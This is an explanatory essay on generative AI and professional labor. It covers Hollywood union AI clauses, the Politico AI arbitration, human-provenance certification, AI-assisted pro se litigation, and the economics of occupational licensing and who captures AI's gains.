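The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its members feared that studios would generate scripts with AI and hire writers only to revise them, which pays much less than writing a script, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Translation agencies had already made a similar change by hiring freelancers to correct machine translations, known as post-editing, and the freelancers had no contract that stopped the agencies from cutting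 their rates.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, explains the clauses that ended the dispute:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the agreement's term for scripts and similar work.
- If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text, the text can't reduce her pay or her credit. It also can't cost her "separated rights", the extra rights that the author of an original script keeps.
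- The studio must tell her if any material it gives her contains AI text.
- The studio can't require her to use AI. She may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- Studios must meet the guild to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it.
- The guild may still argue that training AI on writers' scripts breaks the agreement or the law.

The second clause has the most direct effect on pay. Suppose, hypothetically, that a studio pays $100,000 for a new script and $35,000 for a rewrite. Without the clause, the studio could generate a draft for almost nothing and pay a writer $35,000 to fix it. Under the clause, the writer counts as the script's first writer and gets $100,000, so using an AI draft doesn't reduce her fee.

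Studios kept a good deal of freedom. They may still give a writer an AI draft and tell her to base her script on it, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump. The AI clauses also don't require studios to order any scripts, although other parts of the 2023 agreement set minimum sizes for television writing teams.

### What the unions won in 2026

The writers' next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the AI clauses and adds one about training. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. The guild can't veto the license, and payment isn't guaranteed. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI.

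The guild's main concern was its health fund, which was short of money partly because fewer writers had jobs. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the negotiators accepted a four-year contract to get higher contributions to the fund. The contract's length may become a serious drawback, because the AI terms are now fixed until 2030 and the technology changes every few months.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won more on AI. In 2023 it had secured consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. The 2026 agreement closes several gaps, described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

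- A replica made from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made from a body scan.
- If a producer uses a replica that already exists, the performer must get at least the daily minimum.
- From July 2027, new productions need a performer's consent to use a replica to dub her into another language.
- Producers can't use a replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

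The strike rule may matter most for bargaining power. A strike puts pressure on studios by stopping filming, and that pressure would be much weaker if they could carry on with copies of the strikers.

The union did less well on synthetic performers, AI characters that don't resemble any identifiable actor. Observers expected it to demand a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Under the tax, a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what an actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused. Instead, they agreed to a statement that they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value", a term the agreement doesn't define. They also agreed to notify the union and bargain before using one. The union can take violations to arbitration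 and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned.

Suppose an actor costs $100,000 and a synthetic performer $10,000. A Tilly tax of $100,000 would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $110,000, so the producer would save nothing. Under the actual agreement, if the producer expects a 30 percent chance of paying $150,000 in damages, the synthetic performer's expected cost is $55,000, which is $45,000 less than the actor's. The union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay could easily cost a production more than $45,000, but a producer who can wait might still take the risk.

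More than 90 percent of voters approved each agreement. But fewer than one in five ballots came back in the actors' vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so the result is weak evidence of how many actors would have gone on strike for stronger terms.

### Have the writers' clauses worked?

The clauses are hard to enforce because a writer may not be able to tell whether an unlabeled draft came from a chatbot. The guild asks members to report any AI material they receive. Its public list of actions on AI, updated in November 2026, contains court briefs, letters and support for bills, but no claims that a studio broke the AI clauses. Studios may be complying, or the two sides may have settled disputes privately.

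Employment has fallen sharply since 2022. The first row below comes from TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The next two come from WGA data for the first three quarters of 2022 and 2024, and the last is earnings divided by the number of writers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television writing jobs, 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons | 3,138 | 1,819 | −42% |
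| Screenwriters working | 1,947 | 1,651 | −15% |
| Screenwriters' total earnings | $356.9 million | $333.9 million | −6% |
| Average per working screenwriter | $183,000 | $202,000 | +10% |

The guild blames the loss of television jobs on people canceling cable, streaming services ordering fewer series, and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. It does not blame AI. The decline lasted into 2025, when 27 percent fewer members of the guild's western branch reported any earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, WorldPing's summary of a Deadline article.

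Writers who still had film work earned more on average, before adjusting for inflation, perhaps because the writers who lost work were the lowest paid. Minimum pay could also produce this pattern, since it stops a studio from paying less for each script but doesn't make the studio order more scripts. We can't tell whether the AI clauses saved any jobs without a comparable group of writers who didn't have them.

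### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, have enforced their AI clause. Their first union contract, from 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI used to gather news must also meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

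The union filed grievances in August 2024 over two AI tools. One posted live summaries of events such as the Democratic National Convention on Politico's homepage, and the other wrote 500-word reports for subscribers that cited the journalists' articles. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports. Politico had given no notice, and both tools had published errors without an editor's review. The arbitrator wrote that AI used this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

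Politico's managers said they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The union clearly won, but it took 21 months, and the arbitrator's criticism of the tools' quality could weaken as a precedent if they stop making mistakes. The duty to give notice applies however good the AI is, but it only delays a tool's introduction. Politico could introduce a better tool after 60 days' notice and real bargaining, have an editor check its output, and still need fewer reporters.

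### Why few professions can copy Hollywood

Most workers exposed to generative AI have no union to negotiate such clauses. Kinder, Briggs and colleagues (2024) call this a "great mismatch" in the Brookings report *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*. In finance, one of the most exposed industries, unions represented only about 1 percent of workers in 2023. Education has more union members but only medium exposure. Nearly a third of government employees belong to unions, so a public agency's lawyers may be better placed to negotiate over AI than a bank's analysts. LanguageLine's interpreters, whose hours and breaks have shrunk, are still trying to organize.

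Hollywood's writers also bargain with all the major studios at once, so none of them can undercut the others by replacing writers. If a single accounting firm promised to keep its juniors instead of using AI, its clients could move to a cheaper competitor. Kinder and colleagues suggest learning from California's Fast Food Council, where worker and employer representatives set standards for a whole industry.

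Competition law is also an obstacle for freelancers, because it forbids businesses to agree on prices and usually treats a freelancer as a business. American law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but generally not independent contractors. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The court treated their boycott as price-fixing because they were in private practice.

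Screenwriters also move from project to project, but studios hire them as employees, so their union can set minimum pay. Freelance translators who jointly refused to post-edit for less than €0.08 a word could be breaking the law. The European Union loosened its rules somewhat with 2022 guidelines that let self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively in some situations, such as when they depend on one client for at least half their income.

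### Proving that a person did the work

Professionals who can't bargain together might still earn more if they could prove that a human did their work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) argues that governments should treat verification of human work as a system workers depend on for their living, rather than as a luxury label for consumers.

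They expect buyers to pay extra for a person's attention, as in therapy; a work's human origin, as in art; and someone who takes responsibility, as a doctor does. Their test is whether the human contribution is part of what the client is buying. A novelist who uses AI to check her spelling would probably pass, but a therapist who reads out a chatbot's replies would not.

The proposed system has five requirements:

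- It should record how people made the work, because software that scans finished text for signs of AI is unreliable.
- For mixed work, it should state who wrote, who reviewed and who is responsible.
- It should confirm a person's role without constant monitoring.
- Workers should be able to take their records from one platform to another.
- Independent auditors should check any system that scores how human a worker or a work is.

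Experiments suggest that some buyers value human origin. McGurk and Khachaturov cite one in which people rated the same artworks more highly when a label named a human creator. Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas ran auctions in which people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even slight AI involvement reduced bids disproportionately.

These results concern art, where people may care about the maker. Businesses that needed stock photos bought labeled AI images at the same price as human ones. McGurk and Khachaturov also concede that the market for certified human work may support few people and that wealthy buyers may make up much of it.

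The auction results also suggest that the proposal would give illustrators a strong reason to hide their use of AI, since one who admits using it to clean up a background might lose most of the premium. Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a tamper-evident history to a file, can record edits and AI use but can't establish whose judgment shaped the picture. Filming an illustrator at work would be better evidence, but it would give clients and platforms a new way to monitor her.

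Even accurate labels for human work can fail to help professionals or their clients. If a platform controls certification, it can keep the extra money clients pay for human work, and an illustrator who leaves may lose her certification record. A professional can also sign for work she has barely checked, so the client pays for a responsible human but gets little more than someone to blame if the work is wrong.

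### Which protections help newcomers?

Some protections mainly help people who are already established. Any payment for training AI on old scripts would go to people who have sold scripts. Notice clauses protect current staff, and an employer can comply with them while hiring fewer beginners. From July 2027, a writer will also have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the writers' health fund, up from $46,759 in mid-2025, which will exclude some people with little work.

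Minimum pay helps a newcomer who gets hired, because she can't be talked into accepting less. But it may keep other newcomers from being hired if they could compete with AI or experienced writers only by charging less.

Staffing rules help newcomers more because they require employers to fill positions. From 2027, the writers' agreement will require more streaming series to employ two writers besides the showrunner during filming. Less experienced writers may get some of these jobs and learn how a script becomes an episode. The agreement also guarantees more of the lower-paid screenwriters a second paid draft. The directors' 2026 agreement includes employer-funded AI training, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, but this helps beginners only if they can get into the program.

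A label certifying human work could help newcomers more than reputation does, because a beginner can prove that she drew a picture long before she has a hundred good reviews. How much it helps depends largely on the fee. Suppose certification costs $500 a year and lets illustrators charge $20 more per picture. An illustrator who sells 200 pictures a year gains $3,500, while a beginner who sells ten loses $300. If the fee were instead 5 percent of the extra $20, they would gain $3,800 and $190.

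## Who gains when professional closure weakens?

When a lawyer or translator loses income to AI, somebody else usually pays less or earns more. Suppose a law firm charges a client $1,000 for a contract and pays $600 of that to the associate who drafts it. With AI, a paralegal can draft the contract instead. The table uses invented figures to show four ways to divide the associate's $600.

| | Paralegal | AI supplier | Client, through a lower price | Law firm, in extra profit |
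|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms compete for clients, and AI suppliers compete too | $200 | $20 | $380 | $0 |
| The client has no other firm to go to | $200 | $20 | $0 | $380 |
| Law firms compete for clients, but only one company sells the AI | $200 | $350 | $50 | $0 |
| Law firms compete for clients and for skilled paralegals, and AI is cheap | $400 | $20 | $180 | $0 |

The table leaves out the associate's next job, which may pay less. It also leaves out people who couldn't afford a contract at $1,000 but would buy one at $620.

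### Clients who went without help

Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets professions exclude outsiders, and in return the professions maintain practical expertise and apply it for everyone else. They think the bargain suited an age of print but is now failing. In their view, most people can't afford a first-rate professional, or any professional at all. Professionals rely on old-fashioned methods that outsiders can't follow, and the best expertise reaches only a few people.

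Professionals often reply that a machine can't exercise judgment. Susskind and Susskind answer that clients ask for judgment because they are uncertain what to do, so a machine only has to handle uncertainty better than a person would, and it can do so without reasoning like one. Their argument is convincing for tasks such as classifying a photograph of a skin lesion, but less so when the client doesn't know which facts matter, as with the patient who never told a chatbot about his diabetes.

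Many people who need a lawyer don't have one, and they can gain from a chatbot without any lawyer losing a fee. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems, according to Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*, an announcement of a 2022 study by a major funder of legal aid. Among those who had not sought help for a problem, 46 percent gave cost as a reason (Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022)).

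*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterward. These plaintiffs filed about 55 percent more cases per quarter, while cases filed through lawyers fell by only 3 percent, and there was no clear sign that lawyers had lost clients. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise, concentrated in cases that rely on formulaic documents. Neither study can establish that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes this criticism of Shah and Levy's paper.

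People who can file a case more easily won't necessarily win it. Among complaints filed by people without lawyers, Cohen-Sasson compared those whose style resembled AI writing with the rest. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may have made weak cases look respectable enough to file.

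Some plaintiffs probably still benefited. About 20 percent of self-represented cases settled before AI and 23 percent afterward, according to Shah and Levy's figures in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's case counts, those rates would mean roughly 1,480 settlements a quarter, up from 830. But a settlement can be bad for the plaintiff, and every extra case burdens the defendant and the court.

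The poorest people don't seem to have gained the most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent. In Britain, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a survey by the legal reform charity JUSTICE and university researchers, found that 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot for help. The chatbot users were younger than the others and more likely to be male and employed. Only 6 percent of them relied on AI alone, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor than people who hadn't used a chatbot (34 percent compared with 45 percent).

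Some people in the survey used chatbots to check on solicitors they had already hired. One asked about a solicitor who had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Clients who can judge a professional's work are better able to dispute the bill.

Clients could also lose some quality if closure disappeared. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), says that licensing is meant to protect the quality of legal services but can also prop up lawyers' earnings. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated both effects for occupations that only some states license. For every $10 that a license adds to the price, clients value the improvement in quality at about $8. They would therefore gain only about $2 if the license were abolished, but the full $10 if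 AI cut the price by that much and kept the quality. Like other comparisons between states, this one provides little evidence about lawyers and doctors, who are licensed in every state.

### Workers in other occupations

Licenses can lower the pay of workers in jobs that don't require one. Suppose a waiter could also work as a barber. If barbers need a license and he doesn't have one, he can't credibly threaten to leave for a barbershop, so the restaurant can pay him less.

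In *The Spillover Effects of Labor Regulations*, Dodini (2023) tested this by comparing similar workers on either side of state borders where licensing rules differ. Where the licensed share of workers with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher, earnings were 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower across occupations, or $800 to $1,150 a year for someone who earns $50,000. The losses were largest for women, black workers and foreign-born Hispanic workers. For every dollar workers gain from a license in their own occupation, they lose about $2.23 because of licenses in others.

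Dodini thinks weaker outside options are a likelier cause of the lower earnings in unlicensed jobs than crowding by people shut out of licensed ones, because employment in the unlicensed jobs fell. Changes in who does the work may account for about a third of the lower earnings. AI won't reverse the effect on its own, since a waiter who uses a chatbot still needs a license to work as a barber. The result is a better argument for loosening licensing rules than for relying on AI.

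Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, sees a more direct benefit. Computers made information easier to obtain, which helped professionals who use it to make decisions, but they also eliminated many clerical jobs in the middle of the pay scale. AI can help with the decisions themselves, so people with less training could take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and professors, and earn more while clients paid less. Autor presents this as a possibility, not a forecast.

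Autor's main example is nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe medicine, which only physicians could once do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor mainly credits institutions. The occupation's founders had to create training programs and a certificate, then change the law despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Nurse practitioners also need a master's degree, so entry to the new occupation is restricted too.

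Autor expects AI to help people who already have some relevant training. An electrician might learn to replace an unfamiliar fuse box from a YouTube video, but an amateur who tries it could start a fire. The results at IG fit this view, because marketing specialists made better use of AI drafts than technology specialists did.

### When does technology make skills more valuable?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, set a stricter standard. They distinguish five kinds of technology by what each does to the value of workers' expertise:

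| What the technology does | Example | Value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | An electric cable stripper | Rises or falls, depending on prices |
| Improves existing machines | A faster cable stripper | Rises or falls, depending on prices |
| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
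| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which need skilled installers | Rises |

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. A nurse practitioner who uses AI to diagnose harder cases does work that doctors already do, so doctors may lose out unless they can move on to even harder cases. Acemoglu and colleagues still want looser licensing rules, because established professionals could otherwise stop others from using better tools.

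Taxi driving has already changed in this way. Ride-hailing apps let people carry passengers without memorizing a city or holding a taxi permit. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Passengers gained, and so did new drivers who preferred this work to their alternatives, but established drivers lost. Driverless taxis may now take the new drivers' jobs too. The paralegal who starts drafting contracts faces the same risk if an AI agent learns to draft them without her.

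Workers' gains can be more secure when AI removes an obstacle that has little to do with their main skill. On a Chinese delivery platform, couriers with impaired hearing used to get worse reviews because they had to phone customers. A tool that converted speech to text and back closed the gap in reviews.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, easier entry reduces wage inequality between occupations, but larger productivity gains for highly skilled workers more than offset this.

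### Employers that keep the savings

An employer can keep what it saves with AI if its clients can't find a lower price and its workers can't find a better offer. Azar and colleagues measured part of the second condition and found that pay now has less effect on whether workers leave American jobs exposed to AI. A weak job market could also explain this finding, but workers' ability to find better offers is the best-measured of the forces that divide the gains.

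The evidence on prices comes from individual markets and is mixed. KPMG and the direct clients of Belgian translators pay less than they used to, and buyers of ebooks and stock images have more choice, but American law firms' hourly rates have risen. Translation agencies pay freelancers less, but the fall in traditional language companies' revenue suggests that the agencies haven't kept all the savings.

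Prices also affect whether workers gain from being more productive. But Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how far prices will fall, and Hosseini and Lichtinger assume rather than estimate how strongly buyers in their model respond to prices.

Employers may prefer technology that produces less if it gives them a larger share. Suppose a team produces $100 an hour and its specialized knowledge lets it claim $60. A system that makes the team easy to replace might reduce output to $90 and the team's pay to $40. The economy would lose $10 an hour, but the employer would keep $50 instead of $40. Acemoglu and colleagues think such incentives help explain why companies invest too little in AI that makes workers more valuable.

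### Companies that own the AI

Tholen (2026) argues in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI turns graduates' knowledge into an asset that earns its owners rent, meaning income from controlling access to something scarce. Developers train models on what experts know, then charge employers for access. A degree used to pay because it certified abilities that few people had, but employers can now get some of those abilities by subscription.

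More competition among AI suppliers should help clients and employers, as in the example of the contract. It may not help graduates, because cheaper models make them easier to replace. Tholen also argues that competition between chatbots hides a lack of competition among the companies that supply them. All chatbots depend on chips and data centers controlled by a few companies, and Nvidia alone makes more than 80 percent of high-performance AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore collect rent from their customers and pay it to their own suppliers.

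Susskind and Susskind also warned that technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers. The reviewer in SCL's *Book Review* thought this was the most likely outcome and doubted that expertise would become more widely available as a result. A supplier would find it harder to overcharge a law firm that can run an open model on its own computers, though the firm would still have to buy the chips.

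Tholen's theory covers who is in a position to collect the gains, but Tholen doesn't measure how much they collect. Many AI companies lose money, which Tholen attributes to heavy early investment. Marxist critics object that income counts as rent only if profits stay above the average. Tholen replies that the argument is about how owners earn their income, so it doesn't depend on unusually high profits. That makes the theory hard to test, and the size of the profit matters a great deal to who gains. Nvidia's market share doesn't show whether AI suppliers keep $20 or $350 of the associate's $600.

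The language industry gives a rough indication of who gains. Technology companies there took a larger share of client spending in 2025, but total spending fell.

### Where do displaced professionals go?

The associate may recover her $600 if she finds other work at the same pay. Susskind and Susskind expected professionals to move into new roles rather than become unemployed, at least in the medium term. They listed 13 roles, including data scientist and process analyst, but noted that many require skills the professions don't teach. Autor thinks the people whose expertise AI displaces are unlikely to be those whose expertise becomes more valuable.

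Economists have measured losses of this kind for older technologies. The workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study lost jobs that paid well above their alternatives, but most had no college degree, so lawyers and translators may fare differently. The Danish chatbot users who changed occupation did well, but that study doesn't identify people who lost their work to AI. People who move by choice usually do so for a better job.

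Age probably matters a lot. The translators in the British survey were 54 on average. A translator that age who spends two years retraining and retires at 65 has nine years to earn back the cost, while a 25-year-old paralegal who does the same has 38.
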